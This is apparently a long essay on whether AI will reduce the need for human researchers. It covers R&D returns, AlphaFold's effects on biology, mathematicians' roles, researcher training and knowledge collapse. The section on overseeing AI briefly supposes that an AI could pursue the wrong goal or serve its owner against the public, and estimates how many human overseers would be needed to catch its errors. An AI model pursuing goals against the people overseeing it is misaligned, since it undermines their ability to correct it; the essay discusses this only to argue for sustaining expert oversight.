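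Researchers don't yet use AI mainly for the tasks where it would help most. In 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, they used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which the 528 researchers in an accompanying survey rated as the most important tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. AI adds little to R when it speeds up a step that wasn't the bottleneck, even if it saves a lot of time.

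### Which assumption economists defend

The most prominent defender of the bottleneck argument is the Stanford economist Charles Jones, one of the four who measured falling research productivity. He calls the steps that machines can't do weak links because they limit the whole process. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that he expects AI to be probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, so his caution about growth doesn't come from doubts about AI's abilities.

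Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model of the whole American economy, in which both goods and ideas come from many tasks. Each task is done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, like code and human review in software. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links disappear. Infinite incomes are not a literal forecast, and Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

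In this model, machines eventually take over every task, and human researchers are necessary only while machines do some task worse or at greater cost. The formula with a bottleneck therefore describes one period and the formula with perfect substitutes a later one, so the disagreement is largely about when the second period begins. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the disagreement between the two groups mostly to weak links.

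AI's recent results in mathematics support the blogger's view in at least that field. Many people expected proving theorems to remain a weak link for much longer. The evidence is much weaker for fields that need experiments. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three differ so much between, say, number theory and cancer research that a single forecast for all researchers is unlikely to be right.

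#### When the bottleneck is not a person

The remaining bottleneck may also be something other than researchers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of producing another hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of testing one in the physical world is not. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled about every nine years, despite great advances in computational drug design. One reason is that clinical trials need volunteers. AI could make volunteers harder to find, because treatments tailored to small groups of patients leave fewer people eligible for each trial.

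A shortage of patients, rare materials or time on a particle accelerator limits human and machine researchers alike. Spending on trials and equipment may then do more for progress than adding researchers of either kind, and it creates jobs for nurses, technicians and engineers as well as for PhDs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every model call and simulation also costs money, so laboratories have to choose which ideas to pursue well before an experiment. Someone with research judgement could save a laboratory a lot of money at that stage, unless AI is better at it.

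### What research is worth and who pays for it

Benjamin Jones and the economist Lawrence Summers worked out what society gets back from R&D in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). Imagine that a country stops all R&D for a year. It saves the share x of its national income that it normally spends, but it loses that year's growth, g, and is poorer by that amount in every later year. At an interest rate of i, the permanent loss is worth g/i today. The average return on each dollar is therefore

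g / (i · x).

With growth of 1.8 per cent, an interest rate of 5 per cent and R&D spending at 2.7 per cent of income, society gets back about $13 for each dollar spent. Jones and Summers also allowed for delays, the cost of new equipment and growth from other causes. Even with very cautious assumptions, they found it hard to get the return below $4.

The research group Epoch AI is more sceptical about R&D in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It cites an official estimate that private R&D raised American productivity by only about 0.2 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Adding public R&D brings the total to about 0.4 per cent, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour of work. The rest came from more equipment, better management, learning on the job and so on. Epoch AI also objects that Bloom and colleagues attributed all productivity growth to research without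 support.

Even with Epoch AI's 0.4 per cent in the formula instead of 1.8, society gets back about $3 for each dollar, so R&D is worth far more than it costs on either figure. These are average returns, and the next dollar probably earns less because funders try to pick the best projects first. Still, a lower cost makes more projects worth doing. A study worth $70,000 to society becomes a good investment if AI cuts its cost from $100,000 to $55,000.

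#### Public budgets

Legislatures set a budget for research, and agencies then find out how many projects it will pay for. Nobody can look up the price of a discovery, so a fall in that price doesn't prompt anyone to buy more. The benefits also arrive years later and go partly to other countries, which gives politicians little reason to raise the budget.

If the budget stays the same, the demand elasticity is 1 and the number of researchers falls, as in the laboratory with a fixed grant. Politicians might even cut the budget on the grounds that the same research now costs less. *Could AI slow science?* describes a common view among technologists that AI has arrived at a good time, because American science has recently faced cuts and AI "could replace the need for a large scientific workforce". A government that followed this reasoning would treat demand for research as inelastic even though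 the returns are high.

Research budgets may also grow. If AI makes the economy richer, a government that spends a constant share of national income on research will spend more in total. However, researchers' pay usually rises as a country gets richer, so the extra money may not pay for more researchers. Rivalry between countries or a run of visible medical advances could persuade voters to support a larger share. Direct evidence is scarce because the cost of research has never fallen by as much as AI might reduce it.

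#### Companies

A company responds to prices, but it counts only the profit it can keep. If R&D returns $3 to society and the company captures $1.20 of that, it will stop investing long before society would want it to. Lower costs should lead it to do more research, and companies' demand for research could well be elastic. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, have thousands of possible drugs they can't afford to test.

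Epoch AI thinks companies will mostly use AI for work other than research. American companies invest about $5 trillion a year in buildings, machines and other capital, and $1 trillion in R&D. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Anyone who can automate work will earn the most by automating the work with the highest total wages, and very little of that is research.

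This argument is about where most of AI's value will come from, so we can't infer from it whether research will shrink. R&D could account for a twentieth of AI's value and still employ twice as many people as it does now. But the argument does give us reason to doubt that companies will spend most of their savings from AI on research.

Epoch AI also expects AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can take over R&D completely, because research involves much more than reasoning. It listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone, and just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The argument fits laboratory research well, but it is much less true of pure mathematics, where AI proved some of the most famous conjectures before it had replaced many office workers.

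In *The Economics of AI in Academic Research* (Frechette, 2025), the head of a company that makes an AI research tool argues that time is the main limit on how many papers researchers use, and that they will read and write more papers because AI saves them time. It is plausible that they will read more, but the people who read papers mostly don't pay the people who write them, so a professor can find ten times as many papers worth reading without the university hiring anyone.

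### What happened after AlphaFold

AlphaFold's release is one of the few cases where a costly step in research suddenly became almost free. Finding one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. If scientists had wanted only a fixed number of structures, they could have stopped most of these experiments.

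Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024 and found that the experiments continued at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold's release. Leading journals also published the results about as often as before. More than 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. There was little sign that they had moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

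One explanation is that a prediction doesn't replace an experiment. About a tenth of the building blocks that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are in the wrong position. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know the protein's shape when it binds to a drug. Another possible explanation is that many of these scientists have permanent posts and prefer to continue the work they trained for. Hill and Stein think the steady flow of publications is some evidence against this, but they don't rule it out.

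AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein structures by experiment. The most common method needs a similar known structure as a starting point, which unusual proteins often didn't have. By the end of the period, scientists using this method started from an AlphaFold prediction for over half of the proteins that lacked one. Yet they didn't produce many more structures. Demand for experiments neither collapsed nor clearly grew, which would make sense if funding or access to equipment limited how many they could do.

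AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists studied, even in research that was not about structure. Hill and Stein followed research papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers about structure. Only about 8 per cent of proteins in the database had a known structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions gave researchers far more new information about the rest. Research on the proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the others, depending on which of three ways the papers were counted, and the difference reached 35 to 40 per cent in 2024. By then, papers on these proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that AlphaFold caused the increase.

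The estimate is relative, so it doesn't show that AI led to more research overall, as is often claimed. Suppose half of all papers had been about the newly predicted proteins and half about the others, and the total stayed the same. A 20 per cent relative increase would then mean 9 per cent more papers on the first group and 9 per cent fewer on the second. Biologists may have done more research or moved to new subjects. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) presents its own findings as evidence that AlphaFold redirected research. The relative increase shows that scientists had plenty of questions this information could help them study, but not that anyone paid for more scientists.

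Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite Cavalli's study as evidence that laboratories hired biologists, while Hill and Stein report that it found laboratories run by life scientists hired computer scientists. In both accounts, the laboratories wanted skills they lacked.

Pharmaceutical research has not yet followed. Hill and Stein found no increase in early tests of possible drugs on the proteins whose structures were newly predicted, although the estimates are imprecise and companies keep many such tests secret. This is probably because biologists must first establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which its structure alone doesn't reveal. Research on how these proteins relate to disease has grown strongly since 2023. AlphaFold removed one bottleneck, and the next was a shortage of slow experimental work that needs many trained people.

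### What scientists do with the time AI saves

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain to look for bottlenecks. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They mostly used that time to do more research rather than working less, so demand looks elastic at the level of the individual scientist.

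About 41 per cent of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Peter Hall reports that 44 per cent thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. This is what the formula with two necessary inputs predicts when M rises and H does not. It also suggests that many laboratories could use more people to run tests, at least until robots can do it. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and still limited mostly to some kinds of chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

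Checking AI's output also creates work. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with a little over five. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says he expects people will still be needed for validation in the short and medium term, even if the models get very good.

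The survey has clear weaknesses. Codreanu and most of his co-authors work for Google, which sells AI, and they recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A longer backlog also doesn't necessarily mean that there is more research worth doing. If AI lets a scientist think of 50 ideas instead of five, the backlog grows even if the extra 45 aren't worth pursuing. The survey didn't measure how good the hypotheses were, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

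About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. The high average return on R&D includes rare discoveries that paid for thousands of failures, and even a large number of safe projects might produce very few such discoveries. If cheaper research mostly means more of the obvious experiments, its returns could fall well below those that Jones and Summers calculated, which would weaken the case for employing more researchers.

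## What researchers contribute besides new results

Even if AI finds new results faster than people do, researchers might still earn a living by checking those results, explaining them, choosing the questions, advising governments and companies, or teaching. Mathematicians have had to think about this sooner than most. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted about three solutions a year to problems on Wikipedia's list of famous open problems from 2015 to 2025, none of them found with AI. In 2026, researchers and AI companies announced 13, all found with AI's help.

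### How mathematicians see their profession

For a long time, someone who proved an important theorem almost certainly understood the subject deeply, had original ideas and could train students, so universities could hire people largely on the strength of their theorems. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker wrote in September 2026 that mathematicians had used some of these things as proxies for others without thinking clearly about the differences. Now that AI can prove theorems, the proxies no longer work. Terence Tao (2026) similarly argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that progress on open problems used to bring new theories, trained students and better understanding, but that an AI company can solve problems without achieving any of these other goals.

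Mathematicians disagree about their profession's future, and the date of their opinions matters. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in Philadelphia in July 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, expected AI to become far better than professional mathematicians very soon. He doubted that the profession would survive in its present form, and was about to join OpenAI's safety team. Yu Deng, another new medallist, expected mathematicians to supply the theories and ideas while AI worked out the technical details. He expected them to count more of the work as technical detail as AI improved. Many of the others held views similar to Deng's.

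These interviews took place before AI's Navier–Stokes and Riemann results in the autumn. So did the publication of Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), which argued in August that AI was recombining known ideas and had not yet built a substantial new theory, but guessed that it would do so sooner rather than later. The autumn results count against the expectation that the hardest problems would stay out of AI's reach. They count less against Deng's view, which relies on people being better at theory. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), even Alpöge, who found the Riemann proof, thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. But the proof is so long that it may contain new concepts nobody has found yet.

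Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible because they demoralise young mathematicians. He argues that proofs only confirm discoveries and that the creative work is in developing concepts. Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic operations and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Galois later explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and it was his theory that transformed algebra.

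The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees, in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, that solving open problems may not be a mathematician's most important contribution. It earns so much prestige partly because it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. But he warns that people who count on AI being unable to pose problems, explain results or build theories will be disappointed. If he is right, these other contributions will keep mathematicians employed only if someone prefers a human for the work and will pay for it.

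### Checking results and taking responsibility

Mathematicians usually need months to check the proof of an important result, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The proof-checking language Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), but someone has to translate the proof into Lean first. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. For the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, that comes to

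166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours,

or about 74 years of full-time work. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. This didn't cost anyone 74 years of employment, because nobody would have paid for the work. But it does suggest that few people will make a living by checking logic.

A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, that the result is new and that earlier researchers get credit. Many papers also come without a Lean proof. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (Guillen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released nearly 400 papers at once in October, some of them wrong and some unreadable. Pagel writes that just under half of the company's results this year came with Lean proofs. If a specialist needed two months to check each of the remaining 200 or so, the work would occupy about 33 people for a year. Even that might not create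 any jobs, because, as Tao points out, journals rely on referees who volunteer and get little credit, so more papers to check mostly means they have less time for everything else.

AI can take over much of the refereeing too. Chu cites research in which AI reviews of articles were better than the best human reviews. After the Riemann proof appeared, about 90 people and their coding agents examined a rival 940-page proof that its author had written without AI. They found 293 false statements and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett doubts that any journal could have done this as fast or as thoroughly.

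Responsibility is harder to hand over, because an AI has no career or licence to lose. Klainerman accepts AI in mathematics only if researchers direct it and answer for the results. Tao suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. That rule could require many people. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a published conversation between two mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich estimates that it takes three to five years of hard work to absorb a deep piece of mathematics. If AI produced 100 such results a year and one person spent four years on each, 400 people would be studying them at any time.

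Journals may not adopt such a rule. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics itself, no matter how much of it AI produced. Employers pay for responsibility mainly where a mistake could hurt someone, as in medicine or engineering. Even there, the number of jobs depends on how many projects one person is allowed to sign for.

### Explaining results

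Tao divides work on a mathematical result into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and writes it up clearly, other mathematicians absorb it, and eventually it gets a settled place in the textbooks. If AI speeds up only the first two stages, verified proofs pile up waiting for a clear write-up. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, because many applications become possible only once mathematicians have fully digested a theory.

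AI does not yet explain its proofs well. In August, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* that the best models explain the easy parts at length and rush through the hard ones. In November, explanations of the Riemann proof appeared within days. A team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof's 17 million lines to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo published a 265-page account written by three AI systems under his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State had Claude draft a 73-page account that states exactly what it assumes without proof. Mathematicians clearly wanted explanations, but a handful of people with AI produced the first ones.

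Explanations also need readers who can follow them, which is a better argument for keeping many mathematicians. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of theorems about structures called foliations without explaining his ideas well. Other mathematicians left the field, and it died. Understanding AI notes that AI could have the same effect on other fields, and quotes Timothy Gowers's fear that the literature will expand enormously without any community of experts who understand it.

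Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more hopeful. He imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and thinks a mathematician there would immediately start asking questions. They would never run out of things to understand. But the library's owner would have little reason to pay the mathematician, since the library already has the proofs.

Barak expects people to keep up with AI because they have always found abstractions that make difficult ideas easier to learn. Undergraduates, for example, now routinely study general relativity and quantum mechanics. This is encouraging for human understanding, but it may also mean that fewer people are needed to preserve it. Thurston wrote that explaining and teaching bring no credit, and Etingof and Gerovitch hope that this work will now earn some. More credit for explaining would change which mathematicians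 get the existing posts without creating new ones.

### Choosing questions that matter to people

Klainerman thinks that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution teaches us little about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical. He would rather know whether fluids behave well from all but a few exceptional starting conditions. Choosing between such questions takes skill, which AI may well acquire. Tsimerman expects it to, noting that people once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would never get beyond contest problems. But the choice also depends on what people want to know, which AI can't settle by becoming more capable.

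People don't need a PhD to have preferences about what research should achieve. Patients, for example, know which symptoms they would most like a drug to relieve. An expert can help them turn this into a question that research could answer, but doing so usually takes much less time than answering it. If AI did everything else, choosing questions would keep most of today's researchers employed only if society wanted far more research.

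Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that mathematics might become like museum curation, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. That would probably require few mathematicians, because one curator can look after a large collection. He also described a future in which AI helps hundreds of people work together on a common problem, which would require far more.

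### Whether overseeing AI takes many PhDs or few

Governments and companies already pay for expert advice, and Chu argues that AI will make it more valuable. Many proposals for managing AI's risks rely on a "human in the loop", someone who checks what an AI does and can overrule it. In November 2026 Chu warned that such oversight will fail if society stops training researchers. People would fall further behind the research frontier until they could no longer correct AI's mistakes or recognise that it was taking research in a bad direction. Thomas Koberda, the other mathematician in *The Dialectical Theorem*, likewise argues that people have to understand mathematics to have any idea of what is going on in the world around them.

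People who oversee AI research might make it worse by overruling the AI. Koberda and Kontorovich recall chess tournaments in which people played in teams with computers. Once the computers were strong enough, a team tended to lose whenever its human overruled the machine. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas in research an AI could be very good at pursuing the wrong goal, or its owner's interests could conflict with the public's. An overseer can notice either problem without being a better researcher than the AI, but probably has to understand what the AI is doing.

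The number of overseers needed depends heavily on whether they are trying to find out if AI makes errors or to catch nearly all of them. Suppose AI produces 100,000 results a year, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and one person can check 20 a year. A random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), so 15 people could find out that the AI makes errors. To catch nearly all of them, 5,000 people would have to check every result, or 50,000 if AI's output grew tenfold.

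But fifteen people can't understand all of research. If it consisted of 2,000 narrow fields and each needed five independent experts, society would need 10,000 overseers, or 2,000 if AI allowed each person to follow five fields. They would also need to do research themselves to stay near the frontier. If this took half their time, the numbers would double to 20,000 and 4,000. These figures are illustrative, but even if they are ten times too low, oversight would employ a small fraction of the millions of people who do research today.

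Chu's argument is therefore a good reason to keep experts in every field, but not as many researchers as there are now. It also gives little support to the idea that a few top experts will be enough. Overseers need to be competent, spread across many subjects and independent of the companies they check, but few need to be among the best in the world. If AI gets so far ahead that even the best experts can't follow it, training more of them won't help.

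Funding this independence is hard. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as AI companies draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what those companies build. Guillen complains that mathematicians have given the companies their ability to understand and control language models, or sold it for almost nothing. He suggests that the public could part-own companies that rely on federally funded research, or that the government could impose a special tax on large technology companies or charge them a licence fee. But he admits he knows of no plan that is both realistic and complete.

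### Teaching

Teaching already pays for many research posts. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) and the Washington University essay both say that mathematicians have jobs mainly because they teach students from other departments, such as future engineers. Baker agrees that undergraduate classes are the main reason most universities employ so many mathematicians.

Suppose each lecturer teaches four courses a year with 50 students in each, or 200 course places. A department with 8,000 places to fill needs 40 lecturers. If they spend 40 per cent of their time on research, the department produces as much mathematics as 16 full-time researchers, and it can keep doing so whatever AI can prove. But if three-quarters of the places go to students from other departments, and those departments drop the requirement, the department needs only ten lecturers. Avigad thinks other departments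 could easily drop it, because engineers will use AI to solve problems in their careers, and a mathematics course that doesn't teach them to do so isn't training them to be engineers.

Kontorovich is much more confident. For the sake of argument, he assumes that AI alone can solve every problem that people and AI can solve together, and that all outside funding for human mathematical research disappears. He still expects universities to employ mathematicians, because most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people. He cites how unpopular remote lessons were during the pandemic and the failure of massive online courses.

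Koberda raises several doubts. An AI might become better company than any human teacher, and students might find less unpleasant ways to train their minds than mathematics. Many universities might also close their mathematics departments at around the same time, after which the culture of doing mathematics could be very hard to revive. Koberda mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently did not do so. Kontorovich replies that universities that keep their mathematicians will do better over the years, and that the others will notice.

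Kontorovich's argument applies best to students who want to learn deep mathematics. Most of the students in Avigad's account want other careers, such as engineering, and may be satisfied with any competent instructor or an AI tutor. Universities can also hire people only to teach. Baker argues that people who devote their lives to studying mathematics teach it best, and expects good teaching to count for more in hiring. But if the department with 40 lecturers gave up research, 24 people could teach all its courses.

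### Who would pay

Most of this debate is about universities, but the private sector accounts for almost three-quarters of research and development in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, according to a chapter K. Flanagan wrote for the organisation. A company might pay someone to take responsibility for a drug trial or explain a result to a regulator, but it has little reason to pay for understanding that it can't use.

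Even in universities, the people who value mathematics most don't control the budget. One respondent in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) expects accountants, administrators and boards of directors to decide whether the subject gets funding. Understanding AI mentions a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study when it argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions. Some mathematicians might not object strongly. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) describes several senior mathematicians who think a future without professional mathematicians could be good for society, provided AI produces more mathematics than people ever could, but it calls a future in which fewer people have the time to think deeply about mathematics "terribly bleak".

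Some people would do mathematics out of curiosity, without pay. But Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that the pleasure of discovery is not enough to sustain science on a large scale, because scientists also want good jobs and careers. In Windows on Theory, Barak writes that states began to pay for pure research only in the seventeenth century. Before then, and often afterwards, scholars depended on rich patrons, private wealth or another occupation. The Medici family supported Galileo, Fermat worked in law and Newton had a post at the Royal Mint. People had good reasons to value mathematics then too, but very few could make a living from it.

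## Whether top experts can be trained without many trainees

Even if a society needs only a few top experts, they will eventually retire. Relying on so few assumes that the society can train their successors without also training many people who never reach the top. Training many people currently serves two purposes. It develops judgement, which people learn partly by doing routine tasks, and it helps identify who will excel, which nobody knows in advance. AI can take over the routine tasks without making exceptional people any easier to find, so a society that found another way to teach judgement could still lose much of its best talent if it took on few trainees.

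### How trainees pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that companies have little reason to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the employee afterward. Professional firms get around this problem by having trainees do useful work while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts low pay at first in return for the training. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer the firm in exchange for being trained.

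*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. In the model, trainees who cannot outperform AI are no longer worth employing, but AI can also make fully trained people more productive. The effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter because the firm has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could end it.

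A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose that a fully trained person produces 1 a year, the interest rate is i, and trainees work without pay for T years. A trainee who can already produce x a year could leave and earn that much elsewhere for life, which is worth x/i. Finishing the training is worth 1/i, but only when it ends. To stop trainees from leaving early, the firm has to teach slowly enough that after t years

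x = e^(−i(T − t)).

The trainee's work, discounted to the start of training, is then worth T·e^(−iT) to the firm. This is largest when T = 1/i. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years, and the trainee starts out producing 1/e, or 37 per cent, of what a fully trained person produces.

AI that does less than this 37 per cent on its own changes nothing. If it does more, the firm has to bring trainees up to AI's level straight away, which leaves less to teach. The table shows what happens if AI can do more on its own but doesn't raise the output of a fully trained person. The last column is in years of a fully trained person's output.

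| AI's output on its own | Leverage ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If mentoring a trainee uses up the equivalent of a year of a fully trained person's output, the firm stops gaining from training when AI's output reaches about 0.9. The value of training someone falls very little while AI's output is below about 0.5, but it has fallen by about half at 0.8. Training is always worthwhile for the firm if a fully trained person using AI produces more than e times what AI produces alone, but it can also be worthwhile at lower ratios. For example, if AI produces 1 on its own and helps a fully trained person produce 2, the trainee is worth 6.9 to the firm, nearly twice as much as before AI.

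This partly supports the few-experts claim. If top experts stay far ahead of AI, training someone to that level is very profitable, but a firm can't tell which trainees will reach it. Suppose AI produces 1, one trainee in 20 ends up producing 20, and the other 19 only match AI. The average trainee then produces 1.95, so the ratio to AI's output is below e even though the best trainee is 20 times as productive as AI.

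Research students have a similar bargain with the principal investigator whose grant pays for their work. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who try out an idea with AI in minutes instead of giving it to a student for a week or a month. The student then misses a chance to learn how to turn a vague idea into a research problem. If a project no longer needs students, involving them slows the research down, and a professor has to choose to do it as mentoring.

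#### Learning from the best mentors

Training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), novices pick up the tacit knowledge of whichever expert they work with, so they compete to work with the best. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet.

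When AI takes over some entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. Experts who previously couldn't afford any novices hire the rest. Output rises at first because machines do the automated tasks better. But if 100 leading experts had four trainees each and now have two, 200 people learn from them instead of 400, so the next generation of mentors is worse on average and growth slows.

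AI could also save experts enough supervision time for each to run twice as many projects, and 400 people would then learn from them again. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, mainly because hiring of juniors has weakened in exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, consider it premature to blame AI for that. Nobody has yet tracked whether young people are ending up with worse mentors, and the only evidence is anecdotes about graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

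### Whether society could lose knowledge

Whatever mentors and employers do, people may choose to learn less when AI gives them good advice. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) show how this could gradually destroy a whole community's knowledge. Their argument has five steps.

1. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful.
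2. People acquire both through the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds slightly to what medicine knows.
3. The doctor gets little of the benefit that this addition brings to others, so people put in less effort than would be best for society even without AI.
4. AI agents give advice about the specific case, which makes effort less worthwhile.
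5. General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, learning about a specific case becomes less useful, so people put in even less effort.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce this to a short formula. If G is this year's stock of general knowledge and E is average effort, next year's stock is

(1 − δ)G + λE,

where δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year and λ measures how much effort adds to the stock. To see the formula at work, let δ be 0.1 and λ be 0.2, and suppose that effort is G(1 − a), where a is AI's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The stock grows if a is below 0.5 and shrinks if it is above. At an accuracy of 0.75 it loses 5 per cent a year and halves in about 14 years.

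In this example, halving the number of people who learn would halve λ, and the stock would shrink at any accuracy above zero. A society with only a small group of experts would therefore be more vulnerable. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, explains that larger and better-connected communities are less likely to lose their knowledge.

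The full model can also have a tipping point. If people cut their effort sharply in response to AI, a community with plenty of general knowledge may keep it while one with less loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount of knowledge a community needs to avoid this loss, and beyond a certain accuracy every community eventually loses its knowledge. In the model, society is therefore best off with only moderately accurate AI. This implies a temporary ban on AI agents while people rebuild their knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. No government is likely to adopt this policy, because its country would get worse advice than rival countries for years.

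The conclusion depends heavily on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. In the example with δ at 0.1 and λ at 0.2, if professional rules prevented effort from falling by more than 40 per cent, knowledge would keep growing however accurate AI became. Mandatory training in medicine or engineering might limit the fall in this way. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it omits older people who keep teaching the young.

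The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is false in mathematics, where AI has proved new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for such additions. In the extended model, some general knowledge always survives, but people can still lose much of it.

Some of the best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research in which the number of questions posted there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Programmers may have stopped learning from each other or moved the same discussions to private chats.

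### What students learn when AI does the work

PhD students seem reluctant to hand over the most important parts of research to AI. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a survey of 3,785 students in science and medicine that *Nature* ran in May and June 2025. More than half used AI at least weekly for their research. The largest group, 44 per cent, were fairly comfortable using it to follow and summarise the literature, but much less comfortable using it to write, analyse data or design experiments. Another 34 per cent were uncomfortable with all of these uses. The students volunteered for the survey, so they may not be representative, and people do not always avoid uses that make them uncomfortable.

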